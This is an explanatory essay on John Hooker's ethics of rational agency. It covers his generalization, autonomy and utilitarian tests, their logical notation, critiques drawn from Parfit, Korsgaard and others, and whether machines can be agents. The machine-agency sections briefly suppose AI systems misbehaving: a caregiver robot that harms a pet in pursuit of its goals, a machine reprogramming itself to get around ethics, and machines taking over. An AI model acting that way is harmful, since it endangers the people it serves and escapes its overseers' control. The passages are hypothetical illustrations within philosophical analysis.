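# John Hooker's ethics of rational agency: the generalization, utilitarian and autonomy tests

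## How does Hooker derive ethics from having reasons to act?

John Hooker, a philosopher and operations researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, holds that ethical principles follow from what it takes to act for coherent reasons. From that starting point he derives three tests for any action. The generalization principle requires that the agent's reasons remain consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. The autonomy principle forbids plans that the agent cannot rationally deny will conflict with another agent's ethical plans. Among the options that pass both tests, the utilitarian principle requires one that the agent can rationally believe yields as much total expected utility as any other. Moral intuition, the unargued judgment that something is right or wrong, plays no part in the foundations. (Readers of moral philosophy may know another Hooker, the rule-consequentialist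 Brad Hooker, whose theory is a different one.)

Hooker earned a doctorate in philosophy from Vanderbilt in 1974 and another in management science from the University of Tennessee in 1984, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hooker, John 1949–*. According to his Carnegie Mellon University faculty profile, *John Hooker*, he has written more than 200 articles, many on mathematical optimization, and founded a journal on the teaching of business ethics. His books on ethics include *Business Ethics as Rational Choice* (2010) and *Taking Ethics Seriously* (2018). He has also written on the ethics of machines with Tae Wan Kim, a fellow ethicist at Carnegie Mellon's business school, and with the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson.

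Hooker opens the 2018 book at an airport gate, where passengers from later zones are boarding with Zone 1 to get luggage space. He imagines how they would defend themselves, such as by saying that the airline should enforce its own rules or that it caused the scramble by charging for checked bags. If people cannot agree about this, he asks, can they agree about immigration or inequality? He wants ethics to be a "negotiation tool" that helps people reach rational agreement on the rules under which they live and work together, and he denies that its job is to judge anyone's character. Voting cannot replace ethics, because people must first agree that they should respect the vote, and voting on that would raise the same question again. The police cannot replace it either, because they would be helpless if every motorist in the city started running red lights.

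An argument that convinces one person may not convince someone with a different outlook. So Hooker wants people to accept a few principles before a dispute arises, and to keep to them even when they dislike the result. He compares this to mathematics, which also establishes results without experiments. In his short manifesto *Doing Ethics with Our Brains* (June 2018), Hooker names just two premises, that reason is universal and that people have reasons for acting as they do.

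### What makes behaviour an action

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by physical causes, whether in neurons or circuits, and by the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation, because we cannot reasonably suppose that the insect deliberated about biting. A person's hiccups are also mere behaviour. But someone who holds her breath to stop them is acting, because she can explain that hiccups are annoying, that people say this works and that it is worth a try. Her reasons need not be good, but it must be reasonable to attribute them to her, and they must be coherent enough to explain what she did. An agent is any being capable of action in this sense, so she is an agent even while she hiccups.

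*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019), a version of the paper reworked for *AI Magazine*, distinguishes reasons from causes with the example of a driver who avoids a bridge where he once had a serious accident. If he avoids it because crossing makes him nervous and he dislikes being nervous, he has a reason, even if the bridge is safe. If he avoids it but can give no reason, the memory of the accident is only a cause, and his avoidance does not count as an action.

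Hooker uses the double explanation to avoid an old problem about free will. A brain scanner can detect a decision to move a finger some seconds before the person is aware of making it, so the decision looks like one more physical event. Some philosophers answer that behaviour is free when a process of reasoning causes it, but Hooker points out that physical causes determine the reasoning as well. He therefore accepts that behaviour can be fully explained by physical causes, and asks only whether it can also be explained by reasons. He admits that agents in this sense may never have been able to do otherwise, but thinks a clear line between action and mere behaviour is enough for ethics. Hooker and Kim offer no full argument for the view and invite readers to judge it by what follows from it.

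Hooker acknowledges that most of these ideas are old. He takes the link between action and reasons from G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), whose work he treats as the textbook account. On that account, the agent wants something, sees an action as a means to it, and so acts. The two explanations go back to Kant, who wrote that reason must take up a "standpoint" outside appearances to think of itself as practical. Thomas Nagel, Christine Korsgaard and others later developed this into "dual standpoint" theories. Hooker takes from Onora O'Neill a reconstruction of Kant's argument that a person's policy must be one that everybody could follow. He drops most of Kant's vocabulary, which he finds unidiomatic in English and likely to bring in ideas he does not need.

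### From one agent's reasons to everyone's

Because a choice rests on reasons, it has a conditional form. Someone who crosses the street to catch a bus has in effect adopted the rule "If I want to catch a bus, and the stop is across the street, and no cars are coming, then I cross." Hooker calls such a rule an action plan; Kant called it a "maxim". The if-part states what the agent takes to be sufficient reason for acting.

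Hooker then applies the premise that reason is universal. Whether a set of reasons justifies an action cannot depend on who has them, so an agent who takes them to justify the action for herself must take them to justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Hooker draws the strong conclusion that every choice for oneself is a choice for all agents. He concedes in the manifesto that he may not know the premise to be true, and says he is assuming no more than science does.

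Suppose a man lies only because it is convenient to deceive someone. By the universality of reason, he has adopted a policy that everybody lie when convenient. Yet he is rationally constrained to believe (he could not deny it without being irrational) that if everybody followed this policy, nobody would believe the lies and his own would fail. Given his purpose, he therefore both adopts the policy and declines to adopt it. Hooker and Kim put the argument in four steps. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons can explain it. Reasons that do not cohere cannot explain it. The principles of ethics spell out the conditions reasons must meet to cohere. Therefore an autonomous action cannot be unethical. The first step needs an "only if" for the conclusion to follow, but their definition of action supplies it.

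It follows that all actions are ethical. On Hooker's account, someone who lies merely for convenience has not acted at all, and the behaviour is "ethically equivalent to a twitch". He describes the ethical imperative as a call to freedom because being ethical means exercising one's capacity for action.

The derivation seems weakest in its use of the word "explain". When Hooker introduces action, he accepts even bad reasons, as long as one can see why the woman held her breath. The liar meets that standard, since anyone can see why he lied. He fails only a stricter one, which requires his reasons to be consistent with everyone's adopting them. Hooker connects the two standards by claiming that self-contradictory reasons explain nothing. But people do act on beliefs that contradict one another, and historians cite those beliefs to explain what they did. One can also dispute the move from justification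 to policy. Hooker holds that to take reasons as sufficient is already to decide for everyone. A reader who thinks "justifies" means only "permits" will disagree, because a cheat might then grant that his reasons would justify cheating for anyone else without deciding that anyone else should cheat.

Hooker's ethics is a form of constitutivism, the attempt to derive norms from the nature of agency. Alan Gewirth's version starts from what agents need. Anyone who acts for a purpose values that purpose and needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all. Gewirth concludes that every agent must therefore claim a right to both, and that by generalization every other purposive agent has the same right. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded this argument in a computer proof assistant and,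 after minor repairs, confirmed that it is logically valid. Validity doesn't establish the premises, so critics can still doubt that needing something gives anyone a right to it. Hooker doesn't use that premise, but his argument depends much more on what counts as coherent.

### Machines as agents

Hooker's derivation does not refer to human beings, and he argues that a machine can also count as an agent. He imagines asking a household robot why it hasn't washed the dishes. It answers that its joints are starting to rust and that washing up would make this worse. When he asks how it knows, it says that its mechanic found the rust at a regular checkup and advised it to stay away from water until it gets a rustproof coating. Hooker argues that if he can routinely have such exchanges with the robot, he can rationally regard it as an agent, even if it has no feelings and he knows its program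 well enough to predict everything it does. He disagrees here with Daniel Dennett, whom he reads as holding that a machine becomes a candidate for agency only when its behaviour is too complex to explain mechanically.

It is harder to say whether the owner *must* regard the machine as an agent, since he could insist that he is only playing along with a clever program. Hooker takes this possibility seriously because people have refused to see humans of another race or religion as moral agents. He is not certain that Gewirth's argument against such people extends to machines, but he thinks that people who choose to deal with a machine as an agent are committed to regarding it as one.

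The owner then has duties to the robot. He may not lie to it for convenience, lock it in a closet against its will while he is on holiday (as long as it behaves properly), or throw it out when he wants a new one. Whether he should also be concerned for its welfare is a separate question that depends on something like sentience, and Hooker doubts that machines as we normally conceive them qualify. He concedes that the world might fill up with obsolete machines that nobody is allowed to scrap. The machines would owe people similar duties, and to the extent they were truly autonomous, they would be honest and would not take over.

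In the June 2018 manifesto, Hooker wrote that no machine was yet autonomous in this sense, though such machines might be "just over the horizon". In their paper, Hooker and Kim argue that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it. A truly autonomous machine would have to produce reasons along with its choices and test those reasons by thought experiment, which requires rational beliefs about matters of fact. They suspect that engineers may achieve this only in limited domains such as driving or household chores.

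Language models can now handle the robot's side of the conversation about the dishes, so the conversation alone is weaker evidence that a machine acts for reasons than it seemed in 2018. A system might give a plausible account of its behaviour that has little to do with how the behaviour came about. Hooker and Kim require the if-part of a machine's action plan to capture the true reason for the action, but they do not say how an observer could tell whether it does. This is especially difficult for them because, if reasons are not causes, it is unclear what makes one of several available reasons the true one. Davidson argued in 1963 that the true reason is the one that causes the action, but Hooker cannot simply adopt that answer, because he separates explanation by reasons from explanation by causes.

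White's *Autonomous Reboot* reports that Ryan Tonkens drew the opposite lesson from Kant in 2009, arguing that a Kantian machine would have to be free enough to act immorally sometimes, which designers of ethical machines do not want. Hooker avoids this problem by definition, since on his account a machine that behaves immorally has not exercised its autonomy. He still has to account for immoral conduct in machines and people.

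### Blame without action

If fraud, like a hiccup, is not an action, then blaming someone for it seems misplaced. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, traces the difficulty to Kant, who identified the autonomous will with the morally good will and so seemed to leave no room for someone who autonomously chooses evil. Korsgaard replies that bad action is defective action. It unifies the agent poorly, but unity comes in degrees, so a bad action is still an action, just as a shabby house is still a house. Pauer-Studer objects that people bent on evil often plan carefully and are highly unified agents. This objection is a bigger problem for Hooker than for Korsgaard, because he doesn't allow for degrees. On his view, even an embezzler who works on her scheme for a year never performs the action of embezzling.

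Hooker deals with blame by giving up the idea of responsibility. Physical and social causes determine what everyone does, and he sees little point in agonizing over how far a criminal who grew up with gangs and abuse is "responsible". When people hold someone responsible, he argues, they really need to encourage ethical behaviour. They can do this only because behaviour has causes they can influence, through education, a supportive environment and, when it helps, punishment. On the same reasoning, there is no need to decide whether a robot or its designer is at fault. Hooker thinks people should repair the robot, and the law may sometimes make designers pay even when they took every precaution, as American product liability law already does with manufacturers of defective goods.

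This is a reasonable policy, and people who reject the rest of the theory could accept it, but it does not support the claim about action. A fine can deter a tax cheat, though not a hiccup, because the cheat responds to reasons and weighs the fine against what he stands to gain. Hooker also still calls behaviour right or wrong after dropping responsibility, so he must explain why the lie is wrong and the hiccup is not. The natural explanation is that the liar had reasons and they failed the test. But then the lie is a failed action, which is close to Korsgaard's view, and "twitch" is an exaggeration.

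Pauer-Studer's solution is to make Kant's principle constitutive of the practice of morality, not of agency in general. A chess player who moves a pawn crosswise by mistake has broken a rule but is still playing chess. If she keeps doing it, her opponent will conclude that she is no longer playing chess. Similarly, a person can break a moral rule and remain a moral agent. If Hooker adopted this solution, morality would no longer follow from having reasons to act, and he would need another argument to show that morality binds an agent who never joined the practice.

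### Why be an agent?

In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch raised a different objection against Korsgaard and J. David Velleman, and it applies to Hooker as well. Even if nobody counts as an agent without meeting certain standards, Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent except that it lacks whatever feature gives rise to the standards, and is perfectly happy without it. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the point with chess. The aim of checkmate determines the correct move, but a player should run if the building is about to collapse. The correct move matters to her only if she has a reason to play. Enoch argues that the standards of agency likewise bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that an account of what agency is cannot supply that reason.

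Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is unlike any game because people exercise it in every other pursuit, and even in asking whether a pursuit, including agency itself, is worthwhile. A shmagent who argues his case is already giving and asking for reasons. Silverstein thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable, since people escape it every time they fall asleep. He thinks the objection fails because non-agents have no reasons to do anything. If an agent wonders whether to suspend her agency, say by choosing a general anaesthetic, the standards of agency determine the answer and may favour the anaesthetic. The question has no answer for a non-agent, just as there is no answer to what a squirrel's reasons are. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* defends a related position, that agency can ground reasons for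 agents even if nobody has a further reason to be one.

These replies work well for an undemanding notion of agency. Ferrero counts as an agent anyone who can shape their conduct in response to reasons and discuss those reasons with others, and he leaves aside whether substantive norms follow from this. Hooker needs a more demanding notion, on which a lie told for convenience is not an action. Enoch's character is then an ordinary liar, who deliberates, plans and has a defence ready, and who might not care that he has not, strictly speaking, acted. Silverstein can set squirrels aside because they do not act for reasons, but it is hard to set the liar aside in that way. Hooker's best answer is probably that the liar is still an agent because he is capable of action, and that by offering reasons he has accepted that they should be consistent. The authority of ethics would then depend on the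 authority of consistency. This answer would not move someone who does not mind contradicting himself, though such a person is a problem for logic as well.

### Dangerous machines that are not agents

Refusing to call a dangerous machine an agent makes little difference to the people who have to live with it. Hooker and Kim describe a caregiver robot that finds its own means to its assigned goals and could put the owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. They call such a machine independent, and object that the usual definitions of autonomy in AI research, law and technical standards describe only independence. They advise making sure that machines that become independent also become truly autonomous. They answer the objection that they offer no engineering solution by saying that the first step is a more sophisticated concept of autonomy.

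Hooker's reassuring claims about autonomous machines are true mostly by definition. He writes that a machine with a full store of ethical knowledge will not reprogram itself to get around ethics, because that would be unethical. This holds for any machine that fits his definition, but it does not help anyone find out whether a particular machine does. The definition is more useful as a specification, which requires designers to build machines that give reasons for what they do in a form that others can test. When a machine falls short of this, Hooker and Kim apply the ethical principles to its human designer. Hooker does not expect every attempt to succeed. He compares building autonomous machines to raising children, some of whom turn out to be "clever scoundrels", and says that people must install safeguards against malfunction as they would with any other machine.

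## When do an agent's reasons generalize?

The generalization principle is a test based on the universality of reason. According to Hooker, an agent passes if she can rationally suppose that her reasons would still apply if everyone who shares them acted as she does. This is narrower than asking "What if everyone did that?" because it concerns only people who share the agent's reasons. It also doesn't depend on whether the result would be pleasant.

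Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, write the principle in the notation of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. An action plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) is generalizable if and only if

◇P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here *a* is the agent, C(a) is the complete list of the agent's reasons, and A(a) states that the agent performs the action. The arrow ⇒ means that the agent regards the reasons as justifying the action, not that they logically entail it. ∀x means "for every agent x", so ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) gives everyone the same plan, and ∧ means "and". P means "it is physically possible that". ◇ is short for ¬□¬ and means "the agent can rationally believe that", in the sense that rationality does not require the agent to deny it. The whole formula means that the agent can rationally believe it possible for everyone to have this plan while the agent's reasons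 still apply and the agent still performs the action.

The three authors borrow this notation for precision. They don't define a formal semantics, which would specify when such formulas are true, or a deductive system for proving one formula from another. So nobody can calculate a verdict from the symbols alone. An earlier version by Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, was weaker, since it said that a plan is generalizable *only if* the formula holds. On either version, a plan that generalizes must still pass the other two tests.

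### Theft, cheating and lying

A shopper sees watches in an open case, with no guard or camera nearby, and steals one. His two reasons are that he wants an item on display and that he can get away with stealing it. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would put their watches under glass and install security systems. The shopper would still want a watch, but he could no longer get away with taking one. He cannot rationally believe that both reasons would still apply, so the theft is wrong.

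Kim and colleagues call the formula, once the shopper's reasons and action are filled in, a "test proposition". Ethical theory requires the proposition to be true for the theft to be ethical, and whether it is true depends on the facts. One could, for instance, ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. They want designers of AI systems to take the principles from ethical theory and the facts from machine learning in the same way. Their example is software that turns on an ambulance's siren whenever this would save time. If all ambulances did so on every trip, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, which would then save no time. The agent here is the software's designer.

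Hooker reports that in many years of teaching he has never met a student who could explain why cheating on an exam is wrong. In his explanation, a student cheats because she can get away with it, she wants a good job, and the grade will help her get one. If everyone with these reasons cheated, either grades would become meaningless and hers would no longer help her, or the school would crack down and she would no longer get away with it. Similarly, someone who lies for convenience expects the lie to deceive, but it would not if everyone lied for convenience. In each case the agent relies on other people not acting on the same reasons.

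### Stating the reasons honestly

An agent could try to pass the test by describing their reasons very narrowly. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with his boss. Traffic is heavy, and he can get away with using the siren although there is no medical emergency. Using the siren for these reasons would generalize because such circumstances are rare, so he could rationally believe that he would get away with it even if every ambulance driver did the same.

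But suppose he would also use the siren if engine trouble made him late to collect his children from day care. Then his real reasons are that it is very important to be on time, that he will be late without the siren, and that he can get away with using it. If all ambulance drivers acted on these reasons, the city would start monitoring them closely, and he could no longer get away with it. Hooker and Kim therefore require an action plan to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning. In symbols, if C ⇒ A is an action plan, and C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan.

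This answers a standard objection to universalization. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thief whose policy is to steal from women dressed in white who are eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. The thief could let everyone adopt that policy, because it would almost never apply again. Hoesch and Sticker (2021), in *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, respond by allowing only morally relevant details into the policy, so they need an account of which details are relevant. Hooker needs to know only which details matter to the thief, who would presumably steal from a woman in blue as well. The drawback is that a thief who did care about the strawberries would pass the test.

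Wide reasons might cause the opposite problem. Parfit's Egoist does whatever is best for himself, which includes paying his debts and taking his medicine. If nobody could will this policy as a universal law, he seems to act wrongly even when he pays a debt. Hoesch and Sticker hold that an action is permissible if someone could perform it on at least one permissible policy. The Egoist is therefore permitted to pay his debt, but there is still something wrong with how he acts, because he would take medicine for his cold even if someone else would die without it.

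Hooker cannot give this reply, because he assesses the agent's actual plan. He may not need it, though, because his rule widens the reasons but leaves the action unchanged. The Egoist's plan is "If paying this debt is best for me, I pay it", and he could still pay if everyone adopted this plan.

### The lie that protected Anne Frank

Critics have long complained that universalization forbids lying even to save a life. Hooker takes the case of Anne Frank and her family, who hid from the Nazis in Amsterdam. When the police asked where they were, their helpers lied and said they didn't know. The helpers' reason was that the lie would help to conceal the family. If everyone with this reason lied, Hooker argues, the police would probably believe none of the lies, but they would be "as clueless as ever". The lie would still help to conceal the family because, unlike a lie told for convenience,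 it doesn't have to be believed to serve its purpose. It therefore passes the generalization test.

This seems right as long as the police have no particular building in mind, since they cannot learn where to look from an answer that everybody gives. But if they already suspect the building, they will search it unless they believe the helpers. Parfit (2004), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, describes a case of this kind, in which a German civilian lies to the police to help Jews escape, and succeeds because the police trust civilians to tell the truth. If everyone thought such lies permissible, the police might stop believing civilians, and then nobody could help in this way. Parfit thinks the lie is clearly justified and treats the case as an objection to Kant's criterion.

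The case also counts against Hooker's principle if the civilian's reason for lying is that the police will believe her. Because an action has to pass all three tests, the utilitarian and autonomy tests can rule out wrong actions that the generalization principle allows, but they cannot permit an action that it wrongly rules out. The same problem arises with Parfit's assassin, who kills a tyrant to end an unjust war and gets past the bodyguards only because hardly anyone else would attempt it.

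Parfit (2017) later argued that Kant's formula can work if Kantians stop applying it to policies and appeal to what *everyone* could rationally will. Hooker could hardly accept the first change, because his derivation starts from action plans, which are policies.

### Reasons or purposes?

In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) distinguishes three ways to understand the contradiction in universalizing a wrong action. On the logical reading, the action would become inconceivable, as false promises would if the practice of promising had died out. On the teleological reading, the universalized policy would conflict with a natural purpose or with a harmony of human purposes. On the practical reading, which she defends, universalizing the action would thwart the agent's own purpose, as happens with actions that work only because they are exceptional.

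Hooker's examples fit the practical reading best. Theft is still conceivable in a world of alarms and locked cases, but it no longer works. But his formula mentions only reasons, not purposes, which matters for some good actions. Parfit reports the objection that universalization condemns refusing bribes, because if everyone refused them, nobody would offer any. Korsgaard answers a similar objection about helping the poor by arguing that if everyone helped and poverty disappeared, the helper's purpose would be achieved, so there is no contradiction.

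As it stands, Hooker's formula does not allow this answer. An official refuses a bribe because someone has offered him one, and that reason would disappear if everyone refused, just as the thief's opportunity would disappear if everyone stole. Hooker could repair the formula by counting a reason as defeated only when the agent's purpose is defeated too. He already reasons this way about Anne Frank when he says the lies would serve their purpose.

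### Would universal theft really fail?

Parfit also doubts the predictions behind these verdicts. Most liars lie when it benefits them, rather than following the rule "Always lie". If everyone did the same, he argues, most statements would still be true, because people seldom gain by deceiving others and often gain by telling the truth. Some lies would succeed because listeners could not always spot them, and some thefts would succeed because owners could not always protect their property. Parfit concludes that Kant's criterion does not condemn self-interested lying or stealing, though it may condemn lying promises.

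This is a serious problem for Hooker, whose formula requires only that it be *physically possible* for the agent's reasons to still hold. A careless shopkeeper is physically possible even in a world full of thieves. Kim and colleagues also read P broadly in another example, where a driver brakes hard with a car close behind, and they count a safe stop as possible "even if this is improbable". By that standard, the watch thief passes the test. For the test to rule out the theft, P would have to mean something closer to "reasonably likely", and Hooker would have to specify the required likelihood.

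### Harmless acts and violent ones

It is not wrong to buy the last ticket to a performance or use the last free tennis court, although this prevents others from doing the same. It is also not wrong to become a doctor, although not everyone can. Parfit uses such cases against Onora O'Neill's versions of Kant's test, which require that everyone could act *successfully* on a policy, or that nobody's success prevents another's. Hooker's wording avoids most of these cases. The tennis player's reasons are that she wants to play and that a court is free. Someone who arrives later and finds no free court does not have both reasons, so the plan does not apply to him. The player can rationally believe that she would still sometimes find a free court if everyone followed her plan.

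Someone who drives to work at five in the morning because the roads are empty is a harder case. Like the thief, she benefits because others do not do the same. She passes the generalization test because, even if everyone adopted her plan, not everyone would want to get up at five. In a town of early risers, the roads would fill up and she would fail the test, although she would be doing no more harm than before. It is strange for right and wrong to depend on how many people share the agent's reasons.

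Violence raises the opposite worry, that the test may permit acts that are wrong. Korsgaard separates conventional acts such as promising, which exist only while people follow the rules of a practice, from natural acts such as killing, which remain possible however people behave. She considers a mother who, to get some sleep, kills children that cry at night. Every mother could conceivably do this, so there is no contradiction on the logical reading.

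The practical reading does better with someone who murders a rival to get a job. If everyone got jobs this way, the murderer would become a target and could not keep the job securely. Wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it. But a person who kills for revenge wants only an immediate result. Korsgaard concedes that a contradiction is hard to find here, and says another of Kant's principles, the Formula of Humanity, handles such killings easily.

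Hooker's generalization principle has the same gap. A murderer who counts on escaping punishment might fail the test as the thief does, but an avenger who does not care about getting caught could still have his grievance and his opportunity if everyone with such reasons killed. Hooker leaves this case to the autonomy principle, which forbids murder because killing someone interferes with so many of their plans. This is reasonable, since he never claims that the generalization principle rules out every wrong act.

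### A computer version of the test

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, supplies the logical machinery that Kim and colleagues leave out. In about 100 lines of code, she added a version of Kant's formula to an existing logic of obligation in Isabelle/HOL, a program that can search for proofs and counterexamples. She represents a maxim as circumstances, an act and a goal, so the purpose is a separate part of the maxim. Following Korsgaard, she prohibits a maxim if it would no longer achieve its goal when everyone adopted it. She had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, because allowing them made the system inconsistent.

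The program proves that lying is wrong and joking is permissible, because only a lie needs someone to believe it. Singh ran eight tests on her version, the unmodified logic and a formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. Her version passed all eight, Kroy's passed two and the unmodified logic passed none. But she drew the tests partly from moral intuition, so Hooker would not accept them all as evidence that the theory is correct.

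Her proof about lying also depends on a factual assumption, which she adds manually, that nobody will believe a particular falsehood if everyone utters it. Singh says this is so widely accepted that most philosophers don't bother to defend it. Parfit's example of self-interested liars need not contradict the assumption, but it shows how limited the assumption is. These liars lie only when it benefits them, so people would still believe much of what they said.

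Singh's program also proves that one may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. She takes the argument from a later paper by Korsgaard, who reasons that the murderer must be hiding his intentions, so the lie is told to a liar. The argument does not cover a murderer who announces what he wants. Korsgaard would simply refuse to answer him. Hooker's defence of the Franks' helpers does not depend on whether the police were honest about their purpose.

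Singh admits that her program cannot rule out tailored maxims, such as "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." She leaves rules for deciding which circumstances are morally relevant to future work. Hooker's generality requirement would exclude this maxim, since John Doe would presumably lie under any other name. But to apply the requirement, a program would need information about what he would do in other circumstances, and Hooker and Kim leave it to human beings to identify an agent's most general plan.

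## What do the autonomy and utilitarian tests require, and how do the three tests combine?

Hooker applies the autonomy principle to killings that pass the generalization test, such as a murder for revenge. The principle forbids an agent from adopting an action plan that she is rationally constrained to believe is inconsistent with another agent's ethical action plan.

Hooker derives this from the universality of reason. Suppose Ann has certain reasons for locking Bob in a room. Bob could conceivably have the same reasons for locking Ann in. Since reasons justify the same action for anyone who has them, Ann endorses his locking her in. Hooker concludes that she is deciding not to do what she decides to do. Her reasons contradict each other, so they cannot explain an action.

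Hooker and Kim argue for the principle differently. Anyone who chooses for herself chooses for all agents, so she is in effect making rules for everyone. These rules are rational as a set only if none interferes with another, and a plan that blocks other people's plans makes the rules incompatible.

Both arguments have gaps. A tennis player who sets out to win can grant that her opponent has equally good reasons to beat her without deciding to lose. Ann could take the same attitude to locking people up. She could also avoid the contradiction by making her own plans conditional, such as planning to go to work unless someone has such reasons to lock her in. The argument from compatible rules shows that when two plans clash, one must be given up, but it doesn't show which.

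### When two plans conflict

Let one agent's plan be C(a) ⇒ A(a) and another's be C′(b) ⇒ A′(b). According to Kim and colleagues, *a*'s plan is consistent with *b*'s when

◇P(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□P(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and the others mean what they meant in the generalization formula. The first half means that *a* can rationally believe it is possible for both agents to act as planned. The second half means that *a* can rationally believe their reasons could never apply together. Either is enough, because plans whose reasons never apply together never clash.

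Suppose *b* plans to cross the street to catch a bus if no cars are coming. She steps off the kerb without noticing a car, and *a* pulls her back by force. His plan is to stop her if a car is coming and she is about to cross. She cannot both cross and be held back, so the first half of the condition fails. But her plan applies only when no cars are coming and his only when one is, so the second half holds. He has therefore used force without violating her autonomy. He would violate it if he pulled her back when no car was coming.

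This result depends on taking her reason to be the fact that no cars are coming. If her reason were only her belief that the street is clear, both plans would apply and the rescue would violate her autonomy. The factual reading is natural, since she does not want to walk in front of a car. But it could justify much meddling, because most plans rest on assumptions that may be false. A man who stops his sister's wedding could say that she planned to marry only if the marriage would be happy. The formula is lenient towards him, because he does not violate her autonomy if he can rationally believe that her reasons do not apply.

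### Consent and coercion

Consent works by adding a condition to a plan. In Hooker's example, a patient signs a release before a robot operates on him, knowing that complications could follow. His plan to travel next month becomes a plan to travel if there are no complications. If complications do arise, the robot has not interfered with that plan. Giving consent must itself be a coherent action plan. Hooker and Kim add that the person must understand the consequences and have a realistic alternative, since otherwise obtaining consent is coercive.

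An agent may also interfere with unethical behaviour. On Hooker's theory, such behaviour has no coherent reasons behind it, so there is no action plan to protect. But the coercion must be minimal, preventing only the unethical behaviour. In Hooker's examples, you may grab a mugger's arm. You may not tie and gag someone to stop him from falsifying his tax form, because that would also prevent many ethical actions, but you could tip off the government.

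Prison blocks many ethical plans. Hooker introduces a principle of implied consent to allow for coercion that goes beyond the minimum. I may tie up a burglar who is wrecking my house if I am rationally constrained to believe that he would restrain me to an equal degree if I were wrecking his. In that case, he has already adopted the policy I am following. The restraint must still pass the other ethical tests, and Hooker does not try to settle when imprisonment is justified. Strangely, the principle gives a gentle burglar, who would never tie anyone up, more protection than a violent one.

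### The bomb in the crowd

Someone who throws a bomb into a crowd may not know whom it will hurt. He is then not rationally constrained to believe that it will interfere with any particular person's plans, so the principle as stated does not forbid him to throw it. Hooker therefore extends the principle to groups. A plan violates *joint autonomy* if the agent is rationally constrained to believe that it is inconsistent with the ethical plans of several other agents taken together, when those plans are consistent with one another. The bomb thrower violates joint autonomy because the people in the crowd could all get home safely if nobody threw a bomb, and he cannot rationally believe that they all will if he throws it.

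Hooker and Kim write the violation as

□P(C(a) ∧ C₁(b₁) ∧ … ∧ Cₙ(bₙ)) ∧ □(A(a) ↪ ¬(A₁(b₁) ∧ … ∧ Aₙ(bₙ)))

Here *b₁* to *bₙ* are the other agents, and ↪ marks interference. The agent must believe that everyone's reasons could apply together and that his action will prevent at least one of the others from acting.

The extension helps with unknown victims but not with risk to a single person. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. He can rationally believe that the gun will not fire, so he passes the autonomy test. If he plans to do this to a hundred strangers, the chance that all of them survive is about one in 80 million, so he violates joint autonomy, although each stranger faces the same risk as before. The utilitarian test would normally forbid even the single shot, but not if enough people stood to gain, and that is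 exactly when one would want the autonomy principle to protect the stranger.

Hooker might reply that a plan is a policy for everyone, and that if everyone with such reasons pulled the trigger, somebody would certainly die. But the same reasoning seems to forbid driving, since some drivers are bound to kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

### Plans that block each other

The autonomy principle protects only ethical plans, and whether a plan is ethical depends partly on that same principle. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and count a plan as unethical if it violates the generalization or utility principle, or if it interferes with a plan that violates neither, "and so on recursively".

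Suppose two drivers arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each plans to cross at once if the bridge is empty, and both plans pass the generalization and utilitarian tests. Each plan interferes with a plan that passes those tests, so both are unethical. But if both are unethical, neither driver is interfering with an ethical plan, so both plans are ethical. Assuming that only the first driver's plan is ethical avoids this loop, because the second driver then has no ethical plan for the first to block. Assuming that only the second driver's plan is ethical works equally well, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

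A rule about right of way would solve the drivers' problem. Violence is harder, because the 2021 condition treats the two actions symmetrically. A killer's plan and his victim's plan to walk home are inconsistent with each other, so if his plan passed the other two tests, the condition would not identify him as the one at fault. The relation ↪ in the earlier paper does better because it runs in one direction. Killing her interferes with her walk, but her walk does not interfere with the killing. Her plan is then ethical and his is not, so she may fight back. Hooker and Kim assume the concept of interference is clear enough for practical purposes and do not analyse it further, so much of the moral judgement depends on a concept they leave undefined.

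### From one's own happiness to everyone's

The utilitarian principle also starts from the universality of reason. Hooker supposes that he values happiness for its own sake, in that he pursues it even when it leads to nothing else he wants. If it is rational to choose happiness for himself, other things equal, it must be rational to choose it for others, so he cannot say that only his own happiness is valuable. Part of valuing happiness is being disposed to promote it, so he must do what he can to promote everyone's, within the limits set by the rest of ethics.

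An egoist can accept universality and still resist the conclusion. He can say that each person has reason to pursue his or her own happiness, a principle that applies to everyone equally, without claiming that only his own happiness is valuable. Hooker needs the stronger claim that each person's happiness gives *everyone* a reason to promote it. Yet Hooker himself uses universality in the egoist's way in the generalization test. When he universalizes the watch thief's plan, he imagines all the other shoppers stealing watches for themselves, not for the thief.

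Hooker could answer that he values happiness itself, whoever has it. Someone who values happiness in that way should care about other people's, but an egoist doesn't value it that way to begin with. A smaller gap in the argument is that it could be rational to choose happiness for others without it being irrational to refuse.

Kim and colleagues write the principle as

◇∀B(E(C(a), B(a)) → u(C(a), A(a)) ≥ u(C(a), B(a)))

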